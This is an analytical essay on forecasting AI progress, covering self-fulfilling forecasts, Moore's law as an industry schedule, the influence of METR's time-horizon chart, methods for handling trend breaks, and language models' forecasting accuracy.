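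Policy decisions affect release dates more than they affect training. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. After a decision like this, a chart of the best public model by date can flatten and revenue growth can slow, even if the best internal model keeps improving. The flattening is a real slowdown in deployment, but it isn't evidence that laboratories' capabilities are improving more slowly, because it results from the choice of release dates.

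If pauses became the known response to every serious incident, their largest effects might come when no pause was in force. A data centre expected to stand idle for one month a year would lose about 8% of its useful time, so investors would pay less for it. Developers would have a reason to spend more on monitoring and to keep other work ready for the chips during a pause. They might also rush the riskiest training to finish it before the next incident. Few developers planned for pauses in 2024 to 2026, so the trend from those years could be wrong under such a rule even in a year without a pause.

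## Allowing for forecasts that change the outcome

Investors and developers get some of their expectations from published forecasts. If a widely read trend line implies that AI systems will soon do a month's work on their own, investors may pay for more chips, and the milestone may come earlier than the trend implied. A forecast of disaster can instead make the disaster less likely by prompting people to prevent it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that looks wrong afterwards largely because governments acted on it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy, because forecasts can change the outcome.

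### When a public forecast can be correct

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Simon studied election polls, which may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). In both cases the outcome $y$ depends on the published forecast $f$:

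$$y=R(f).$$

A public forecast $f$ is correct if $R(f)=f$, where $R(f)$ is the outcome after $f$ is published. If the outcome is a vote share, it must be between 0 and 1, so $R(f)-f$ can't be negative when $f=0$ or positive when $f=1$. If $R$ is also continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then $R(f)-f$ must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

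The simplest case is a straight line,

$$y=a+b\,f,\qquad\text{so the correct forecast is}\qquad f^*=\frac{a}{1-b}.$$

Let $y$ be next year's percentage growth in spending on data centres. Without a published forecast, $y$ would be $a=10$, and each point of forecast growth changes it by $b$ points. $b$ is positive if investors follow one another and negative if they avoid a market they expect to be crowded. The table shows what happens if a forecaster publishes 10 in the first year and the previous year's outcome in each later year.

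| $b$ | Correct forecast | First outcome | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| −0.5 | 6.7 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | −50 | 22 | 36 | 54 | 74 |

Each revision multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by $b$, so the forecasts converge only if $b$ is between −1 and 1. Even then, convergence can be slow. With $b=0.9$, it takes 22 revisions to remove 90% of the initial error, and AI training recipes would change many times before then. If $b$ is 1, the outcome is always 10 points above the forecast, so no correct forecast exists. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon exclude that case by requiring the outcome to be bounded. Spending on data centres is also bounded, because investors have limited money.

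Strongly self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to get right, yet they look accurate even when they are wrong. With $b=0.9$ the correct forecast is 100, but someone who publishes 80 will see growth of 82 and may think the model is nearly perfect. A small error in $b$ also matters much more when $b$ is positive. Raising $b$ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the correct forecast from 20 to 25, while lowering it from −0.5 to −0.6 moves the correct forecast only from 6.7 to 6.3.

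The proof establishes that a correct forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that to find it, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. He also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild to farm prices. With a perfect public forecast, the price swung less and less until it settled, but with an imperfect one it never reached equilibrium. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

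According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on these fixed-point proofs in his 1961 work on rational expectations, in which people's forecasts agree with the outcomes they help to produce. The firms in Lucas's inflation example, which know the central bank's rule, have expectations of this kind. Later economists studied economies with several such equilibria, where the outcome depends on which one people expect. *Epistemic Limits* also cites a more basic objection by Henshel, who thought that people's reactions are rarely continuous and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies.

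Henshel's objection is serious for AI, because rules often have thresholds. Suppose a government will halt a dangerous line of research if the published chance of success is 50% or more, and the research will succeed if the government leaves it alone. Any forecast of 50% or more then makes failure certain, and any lower forecast makes success certain, so no published probability is correct.

### Stable forecasts and good forecasts

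Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to machine-learning models whose predictions affect later data. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, and the higher payments then make default more likely. Let $\theta$ be the model's settings, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data after the bank starts using it, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ its error on a case $Z$. The model is performatively stable if

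$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\ \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Once the bank has used the model and collected the results, no other settings would have fitted those results better, so retraining the model would return the same settings.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

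Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data can shift when the settings change, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. For the data-centre forecast with squared error, $\gamma=\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $b$, so the condition is the same as before: $b$ must lie between −1 and 1. If the data shift more than the condition allows, retraining can go back and forth forever, as the forecaster would under the 50% rule.

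The best settings can differ from the stable ones, because changing the settings also changes the data:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\ \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. The table uses invented numbers for two such coins, where $p$ is the forecast probability of heads. The error is the expected squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

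| Chance of heads | Stable forecast | Its error | Best forecast | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6+0.2p$ | 75% | 0.188 | 83% | 0.183 |
| $0.2+0.6p$ | 50% | 0.250 | 0% or 100% | 0.200 |

The stable forecast for the first coin is 75%, and the coin then does land heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is too high, because the true chance would be 77%. But its error is slightly lower, since it makes heads more likely and the outcome therefore easier to predict. For the second coin, the stable forecast has the largest error of any forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar example in which retraining leads to the worst point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model.

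So a forecaster can build a good accuracy record either by fitting forecasts to the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the world so that the forecasts do well, which they call steering. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that this may also explain human overconfidence in situations where confidence makes success more likely. An AI company that forecasts its own progress can steer, because it also decides how much to spend on making the forecast come true.

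Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always find forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, even when reactions are discontinuous, though these forecasts may have to be random. Under the 50% rule, someone who tossed a coin to choose between publishing 49% and 50% would see the research succeed about half the time, but it would always succeed after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 50%. Perdomo also showed that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of agreement with outcomes and still explain none of the variation in them, as with the stable forecast for the second coin.

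These results need care when applied to AI progress. Perdomo's method learns from many comparable forecasts, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, but the first AI system to automate a research job will arrive only once. The basic theory also assumes that using the same model again has the same effect. A chart that led investors to build data centres in 2025 won't have the same effect in 2027, when the buildings already exist. A central forecast that everyone reads is also closer to the price forecasts and polls studied in 1954 than to a bank's separate predictions about thousands of borrowers.

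### Moore's law becomes a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50* traces his article to an internal document meant to persuade Fairchild's customers to adopt the newest technology, so Moore was trying to influence the market from the start.

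Moore's forecast for 1975 was quite accurate, but Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law owes its later reputation partly to revisions. In 1975 Moore expected the yearly doubling to slow to one every two years by 1980. He thought a new type of memory chip would soon use nearly all the available space, leaving designers little room for further improvement. That chip failed commercially, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore was right about the new rate of doubling but overestimated the number of components per chip, by a factor of up to 5.7 if we take his forecast to mean that the old pace would last until 1980.

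The popular version of the law later settled on a doubling time of 18 months. Over ten years, doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months imply growth of about 1,000-fold, 100-fold and 32-fold. The industry also changed what it counted. By the early 1980s the law was mainly about memory chips, since microprocessors had fewer transistors for their size and would have fallen below the curve. Some of the law's apparent influence on the industry therefore comes from the law being revised to fit what the industry was doing.

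There is good evidence that companies also treated Moore's law as a target. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Moore and his associates at Intel, which he co-founded, promoted the law because Intel relied on other firms for materials and manufacturing equipment. It also credits them with establishing the national and international technology roadmaps, which set the direction and pace of the industry's innovation from the 1990s.

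A roadmap can make a forecast come true by coordinating firms that depend on each other. A chip maker can't print smaller circuits until its suppliers have the right light sources, chemicals and measuring instruments, and each of these is of little use without the others. A supplier has no customers if it is ready a year early and loses them to a competitor if it is a year late. If everyone expects the next generation in two years, each firm does best by aiming for two years. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". He finds that in a group made up almost entirely of trackers, a fully believed forecast can come true even if nobody could have made a correct forecast in private.

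Writers disagree about how much of the trend this explains. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* contrasts the historian David Brock, who thinks the industry in effect made the law hold because it was useful for coordination, with the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks the trend was inherent in the materials. In The Technium, Kelly describes an earlier curve that gave roughly the right dates for the first satellite and the Moon landing, though most enthusiasts expected people to reach the Moon decades later. He asks how the curve could have allowed for a secret Soviet programme, and whether it was self-fulfilling or reflected a deeper trend. If Soviet engineers paid no attention to the curve, a deeper trend is the more likely explanation in this case.

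Moore came to believe that his law had "almost" driven the industry instead of just recording its progress, as van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, chip companies saw the law as a benchmark they had to meet to stay ahead of competitors. This shows that the forecast affected what companies tried to do, but we can't tell how fast chips would have improved without it, because there was no semiconductor industry without Moore's law to compare against. Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that hardly anyone had published research on what determined the pattern.

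Belief in the schedule could not sustain it indefinitely. In 2015 Intel said that the time between its chip generations had lengthened from two years to about two and a half, and its next generation was years late. The industry published the last edition of its international roadmap in 2016 and replaced it with a broader one that was less tied to shrinking transistors. Intel still had strong reasons to meet the target, so rising technical difficulty and cost are the easiest explanation for the delays. Coordination can help firms reach what is feasible sooner, but a forecast that extends a target beyond what is feasible will be wrong even if the whole industry believes it.

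### What AI forecasts have influenced

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises MacKenzie's three degrees of influence that a model can have. People may use the model, they may change their behaviour because of it, or their behaviour may make the world more like the model. The third degree makes a forecast self-fulfilling. His best-known example is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which became more accurate as traders used it.

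Scaling laws clearly reached the second degree inside laboratories, since developers largely followed Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. This produced something like an echo chamber, because as long as the largest runs all followed the same rule, their results could hardly show that more text would have been better. Hoffmann's team found the mistake by trying other ratios of model size to text.

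Executives have also used scaling laws to argue for investment. In a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that scaling laws are accurate over many orders of magnitude, and that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The essay is direct evidence of how he justified the spending. It is less certain whether his argument led anyone to invest, because investors could also see OpenAI's revenue growing and its competitors buying chips.

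METR's time-horizon chart is probably the most widely seen AI forecast. The Indian Express reports that Wall Street investors study it closely, that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres hoping to continue the trend. It says that the claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market may be only a slight exaggeration. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford calls the time-horizon measurements "hugely influential".

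This is good evidence that the measure attracts attention and some evidence that laboratories compete on it. The evidence that the chart increased spending on training is much weaker. METR published the chart in March 2025, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's research compute had been growing exponentially since 2018. METR found that the growth of Anthropic's training compute hadn't sped up by the autumn of 2026. If the chart had greatly increased spending on training, we might expect faster growth by then. However, data centres take years to build, and the chart could have prevented a slowdown, so these findings don't rule out an effect.

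Forecasts and spending can also rise together because both respond to better models. A strong new model extends the trend line and attracts customers in the same month, and investors may care only about the customers. Spending projections can also influence forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast of the time horizon on OpenAI's own spending projections. If OpenAI bases those projections on forecasts of capability, neither adds much independent evidence for the other.

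People have also used forecasts of rapid progress to argue for slowing down. Pachocki's proposed limits on loss are based on his extrapolation of when transformative capabilities will arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination on the pace of progress and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

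Those commitments are documented, but outside evaluators don't by themselves slow anything down. The effect of expected self-improvement is also hard to separate from that of the incidents with AI agents that summer. OpenAI's training pauses followed such incidents, so they are poor evidence that forecasts affect development. So far, it is conjecture that predictions of rapid self-improvement have slowed progress, or that they have sped it up by alarming competitors.

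If both effects exist, $b$ may change sign. A forecast of moderately fast progress could attract investment, while a forecast of an imminent takeover of research by AI could lead to strict limits. $R(f)$ would then rise at first and fall later, and a forecaster who had estimated $b$ from investors' reactions to ordinary forecasts would get the direction of the effect wrong for an alarming one. A warning that leads people to prevent the outcome would also look like a mistaken forecast. METR's researchers gave The Indian Express probabilities from under 1% to around 10% that runaway self-improvement would start in 2026. If none starts, we can't tell from that alone whether the higher figure was wrong, whether the more likely outcome happened, or whether such warnings led people to take precautions.

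### How to measure a forecast's effect

We need to estimate how much the outcome changes when only the forecast changes. Researchers on opinion polls can get close to this with experiments. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which voters learned whether a party was gaining or losing. News of a gain made people more likely to vote for the party, and there was no sign of an underdog effect. Yet Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published studies differ on how strong both effects are. If the effects of polls are still unsettled, even though polls are frequent and easy to study, we should expect wide uncertainty about the effects of AI forecasts.

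A similar experiment with investors would be fairly simple. METR's three doubling times from January 2026 lead to very different forecasts, and all three come from real data. A researcher could show each fund manager one of the forecasts at random and ask how much they would invest in chip makers. Differences between the groups would show how the forecast affects stated intentions. Paying participants according to how their investments turned out would make the answers more credible, though it still wouldn't show what a company does with a budget of $100 billion.

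Corrections to a forecast offer evidence from real markets. If investors rely on METR's chart, the March 2026 correction should have moved chip companies' share prices relative to those of similar companies. But it lowered time horizons by at most 20%, about a third of a doubling or a little over a month of progress, so the effect might be too small to see. Correcting an error in the doubling time itself would be a better test.

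Internal documents would help most with the largest decisions. A laboratory's budget papers might show that it planned to buy 100,000 chips, read a new forecast and raised the order to 150,000 before it saw any new sales figures. A presentation that quoted the forecast after the decision would be much weaker evidence. Researchers could also compare companies that depend on outside investors with companies that pay for data centres from their own profits. If forecasts affect spending mainly by persuading investors, the first group's spending should respond more to them.

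When a system makes thousands of similar predictions, researchers can look in the data for signs that the predictions influenced the outcomes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem. Forecasts of frontier AI are too few and too closely tied to new models for that approach to work well on its own. Forecasters could improve the evidence with little effort by recording, before publication, what they expect to happen if nobody reads the forecast and what they expect if everyone does. The difference is their estimate of the forecast's influence, which others could later compare with results from experiments and corrections.

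## Making a forecast that allows for breaks

In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 167. A forecaster can extend the trend line to estimate the record a year later, but the line doesn't show how likely its slope is to change. A fuller procedure starts by stating the relation and the policies it assumes. The forecaster then decides how much old data to use, fits several curves, tests them on past data and adds the chance of a new break. The published forecast should be a distribution, along with the observations that would lead to a revision. Economists have studied most of these choices for decades, using much longer series than AI forecasters have.

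### Stating the question and its assumptions

A forecast that the ECI "will reach 182" also needs a date and a rule for whether unreleased models count. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores when new results come in, so it is safer to forecast the gain over GPT-6 Astra, with both scores taken from the same edition of the index.

Assumptions about policy belong in the same statement. A forecaster might assume that frontier compute keeps growing three- to sixfold a year, that no government caps the size of training runs, and that no leading laboratory stops training for more than three months. If a government later caps training runs, readers can see that the forecast no longer applies. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how a trajectory would change under a different level of investment, because a decision-maker learns little from a bare probability about whether acting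 would change the outcome. Readers who have no say over the policy also need to know how likely the assumptions are to hold.

### Shifts in the average

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, define forecast failure as forecasts much less accurate than the model's past fit suggested. They argue that its main cause is a shift in a long-run average, such as the average growth rate. In one simulation they changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients of a two-variable model by 30 to 100 times the typical size of its random errors, but kept the long-run averages the same. The data looked almost the same as before. When they shifted only the averages, by three times the typical error, the change was obvious.

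A simple model of yearly growth shows why:

$$y_t=\mu+\rho\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+e_t$$

Growth returns towards its long-run average $\mu$ at a speed that depends on $\rho$. Suppose a model uses a $\mu$ of 15 points a year and a $\rho$ of 0.5. If the true $\rho$ falls to 0.1, the model's forecasts get less accurate, but they are too high about as often as too low. If the true $\mu$ instead falls to 8, then after a year of 8-point growth the model predicts 11.5 for the next year, halfway back to 15. Its forecasts will be 3.5 points too high on average until someone updates its value of $\mu$.

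Forecasts of British productivity went wrong in this way for years. The Economics Observatory describes a "hedgehog graph", in which successive official forecasts stick out like spines from the line of actual productivity, each pointing back towards the old trend. An AI forecaster who keeps assuming a slope of 14 points a year after growth has slowed to 6 will produce the same pattern of errors.

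A common remedy is intercept correction. The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecasts, so that they start from the actual value instead of the fitted one. This removes the bias from a lasting shift in level, but it also carries the latest random error into the forecast. If the shift is $\delta$ and the random errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of the next forecast is

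$$\sigma^2+\delta^2\ \text{without the correction},\qquad 2\sigma^2\ \text{with it.}$$

The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than a typical random error, which is about 3 points for the ECI.

When a forecast for a series of records is corrected by its latest error, that error should be the distance from the trend on the day the model was released. On 1 September 2026 the ECI record was 162.5, which was 2.5 points below the trend line. But the record dated from June, when the trend was at about 162, so the model had been slightly above the line when it came out. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and a correction of −2.5 would have made the forecast 4.5 points too low instead of 2.

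Intercept correction is also of limited use when the slope has changed. Suppose growth slows from 14 points a year to 6. A forecaster who resets the starting point every year but keeps the old slope will forecast 8 points too high each year, though the errors won't accumulate. Clements and Hendry suggest methods that rely more on the latest change, which here would mean using last year's gain as the slope. Since each score has a random error of about 3 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 4 points. Accepting that much noise makes sense after a slowdown of 8 points a year, but not if the slope has hardly changed.

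### How much old data to use

Fitting a trend only to data from after a break can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Older data bias the estimate towards the old trend, but they also reduce the influence of noise, and when there are few observations after the break, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

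We can see this when estimating an average from $v_1$ observations before the break and $v_2$ after it. The expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. In the table below, an index has had four quarterly gains since a break, each with an invented random error of 2 points. The columns show the expected squared error if the average gain rose by 1 or by 2 points a quarter.

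| Earlier quarters included | Break of 1 point | Break of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

After the smaller break, the forecaster does best by including about a year of old data, and even including two years is better than including none. After the larger break, including one old quarter helps a little, but including more makes the forecast worse. A break of 2 points a quarter is about the size of the one Epoch AI found in 2024. Old data are also more useful if the scatter increased at the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

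In practice nobody knows the size or date of the break, so Pesaran and Timmermann tried methods that need neither. In cross-validation, the forecaster sets aside the latest observations, fits the trend from each possible starting date, and keeps the start that predicts those observations best. In pooling, the forecaster makes one forecast from each starting date and averages them.

They compared these methods on artificial series of 100 to 200 observations, with 5,000 simulations for each case. Without a break, using all the data was best, and the two methods were only 2% or 3% less accurate. Pooling did particularly well after some of the small breaks. After large breaks, estimating the date of the break and then dropping or cross-validating the older data worked better. A more refined method, which calculated the ideal number of old observations from the estimated size of the break, was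 usually slightly worse than dropping them all, because its estimates were poor.

Those series were much longer than any in AI. Pesaran and Timmermann advise having at least two or three observations for each constant being estimated, so a straight line needs four to six. With only 17 record-setting AI models, and the last four set aside for testing, cross-validation would rest on very little evidence. Pooling seems safer for AI trends, although nobody appears to have tested it on them.

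For example, METR's January 2026 fits to data since 2019, 2023 and 2024 imply 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings of the time horizon in a year. Their average is 2.9 doublings, which takes the horizon from 320 minutes to about 40 hours. Averaging doublings is better than averaging hours, because the average in hours, about 50, depends heavily on the highest forecast. The newest models are in all three fits and the oldest in only one, so the pooled forecast gives recent data more weight but still uses the rest. Forty hours is close to the work week that The Information reported in November, but one good result, on a changed set of tasks, is weak evidence that the method works.

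### Rival curves

Choosing a curve is a separate problem from choosing the data, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves on held-out scores is a good model for how to do it. At a minimum, the forecaster should compare a straight line, a line with one bend and a smooth curve. The forecaster should test them over the same length of time as the planned forecast, because a curve that predicts the next three months well may be poor at predicting the next two years.

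A model whose coefficients adjust by themselves might avoid the need for these choices. Stock and Watson's *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994; journal version 1996) tested such models on 76 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 1993. Using each series to help predict each of the others gave 5,700 relations. One test rejected stability in over 70% of them, although it should reject only about 10% of stable relations.

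Stock and Watson then compared sixteen forecasting models on the years after 1978. Models that used both series and let the coefficients change gradually were the most accurate in only 10% of the relations, and usually by a small margin. In 57%, the best model had constant coefficients, either fixed in 1978 or re-estimated every month from all the data so far. Re-estimating was safer, because the fixed models sometimes did very badly. Adaptive models often fail to improve forecasts because a lasting change can't be distinguished from noise quickly enough, so their coefficients shift in response to both.

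Finding a break doesn't guarantee that a more flexible model will predict AI progress better. A line refitted to all the data whenever a new score arrives is a strong baseline, and a complicated model should have to beat it. But Stock and Watson forecast only one month ahead. Over several years a wrong slope causes much larger errors, so a flexible model may help more.

Stock and Watson's results also fit poorly with Clements and Hendry's view, because the tests most sensitive to shifts in the average rejected stability far less often than the others. This is partly because Stock and Watson had converted most of their series to changes or growth rates, which turns a lasting jump in level into a single unusual month. But the conversion doesn't explain why they found few shifts in average growth, so such shifts may be less common than Clements and Hendry suggest, even if they are the most harmful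 when they happen.

### The chance of a new break

All the methods so far deal with breaks that have already happened. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that there will be none during the forecast period, and note that a forecaster who can't assume this needs a distribution for the new coefficients. This means estimating how likely a break is and what slope would follow it.

The past rate of breaks is a weak starting point for a forecast. Epoch AI found one bend in four years of ECI records. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 22% in a year and 53% in three years. But with only one event to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than one break a century to more than one a year, so forecasters have to rely mostly on judgment.

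Surveys can help forecasters estimate the probability of a large break. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) considered a threefold acceleration. They estimated the probability that effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

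Those figures aren't the yearly chance of a break. They leave out smaller breaks, and the two years have to end before 2029, so a threefold pace would have to begin by the start of 2027. Only a larger acceleration could begin later. Because the medians come from so few people, they are a rough guide to how much weight an extreme scenario deserves.

### A forecast for September 2027

Suppose the forecaster weights three scenarios, each starting from a score of 167. In the first, the index keeps rising by 15 points a year. In the second, it rises 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate of the acceleration on Anthropic's own index. That estimate may not apply to the whole frontier. In the third, it rises half as fast as in the first, roughly as expected if training compute stopped growing and recipes kept improving. The weights are only illustrative.

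| Scenario | Gain in a year | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 15 | 182 | 50% |
| Faster | 28.5 | 195.5 | 30% |
| Slower | 7.5 | 174.5 | 20% |

The weighted mean is

$$0.5\times182+0.3\times195.5+0.2\times174.5\approx184.6.$$

This mean is less than 3 points above the simple trend, but it doesn't show how much the scenarios differ. The fastest and slowest are 21 points apart, which at 5 points per doubling is an 18-fold difference in the time horizon. Moving a tenth of the weight from the old pace to the faster one would raise the mean by only 1.4 points.

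We can turn the scenarios into a distribution by adding random scatter of 3 points around each score. The median is then about 183, with an 80% range from 174 to 197. The mean is a poor summary because few outcomes fall near 188 and many fall around 182 and 195. Real slopes can take any value, so a careful forecaster would include slopes between those in the scenarios and widen the range further. The forecast also depends on when a break happens. If the faster pace began only in March, the September score would be about 189 instead of 195.5.

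A forecaster who publishes only the trend line and its usual error band would give a range of about 178 to 186. That range would make the faster scenario look practically impossible, even though the same forecaster might give it a 30% chance if asked.

### Observations that would change it

The scenarios also help decide when to revise the forecast. After six months, the record should be about 174.5 at the old pace, 181 at the faster pace and 171 at the slower one. A record above 178 would be a sensible trigger for revising upward, since the chance of one is about 12% at the old pace and 86% at the faster pace. A slowdown is harder to detect. If the trigger is a record below 172.6, halfway between the old and slower paces, there is a 26% chance of a false alarm. Waiting a full year reduces that chance to about 11%.

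When a trigger occurs, forecasters should change the weights they give to the trends rather than replace one trend with another. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the cases without any acceleration. If the chance of a doubling was 20% beforehand, an alarm would raise it to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

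Even a small change in measurement can affect the weights. Suppose the record stands at 173 after ten weeks, a gain of 6 points. The weight on the faster scenario would rise from 30% to about 45%, and the weight on the slower one would fall to 10%. But if 2 of those 6 points came from re-estimating old scores, the weight on the faster scenario would stay at about 30%. The forecast should therefore use a gain measured within one edition.

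Some of the best triggers come from outside the index. Chip orders, a new limit on training or a long pause can show that an assumption has failed months before the scores do. Sarma and colleagues suggest two milestones that would call for a review of slow scenarios: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The most useful observations are those that people with different views expect to turn out differently. In the METR pilot, the superforecasters' median chance of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%, so most of the disagreement between the two groups disappeared. The assumption that AI would beat humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks was much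 less informative, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

### How AI forecasts have done

Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts of advanced AI have resolved to know how well calibrated the forecasters are. The resolved ones show errors in both directions. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

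The AI 2027 scenario made the opposite mistake. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as described. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The group was grading its own work and had to choose which measures to combine, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the finding that progress was slower than described. Still, few forecasters in this field publish checkable numbers and later check them.

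For more distant events, we can only see how forecasts have moved. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer in one year, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. They also report that forecast dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. By July 2026 the site's median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second date was more than six years away, so the rapid shortening of earlier years had at least paused.

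Forecasters should respond to news, so a large revision isn't necessarily a mistake. But good forecasts shouldn't keep moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should do so now. Many years of ever earlier dates therefore suggest that forecasters were slow to adjust, like those who kept expecting British productivity to recover.

Panels still put AGI decades later than the forecasting sites do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Differences in definition explain part of the gap with Metaculus. But the institute has also said that recent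 benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the panel's later dates may partly repeat the error of 2022.

### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters increasingly ask language models for help. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that choosing the most capable model can lead to worse forecasts when growth is speeding up and might suddenly reverse. They tested 29 models with ECI scores from 114 to 155, asking each for five percentiles of its forecast, from the 10th to the 90th.

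In one experiment, models had to predict later case numbers from the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics. The correlation between models' ECI rank and accuracy rank was −0.62, so more capable models generally did worse. When the series grew linearly before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. More capable models thus seem to do worse only when the series has both accelerating growth and a change of regime.

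Real data gave similar results. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for US house prices before the crash and −0.59 for hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because they knew the trend had broken, so the results don't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use. Their measles data are a better test because they include every usable season in US states from 1928 to 1962. In those data, more capable models predicted better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

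The errors came mostly from the top of the distribution. More capable models detected the growth and raised their 90th percentile, but hardly changed their 10th. The higher 90th percentile reduced error in the seasons when cases rose very high, but added more error in the many seasons when they didn't.

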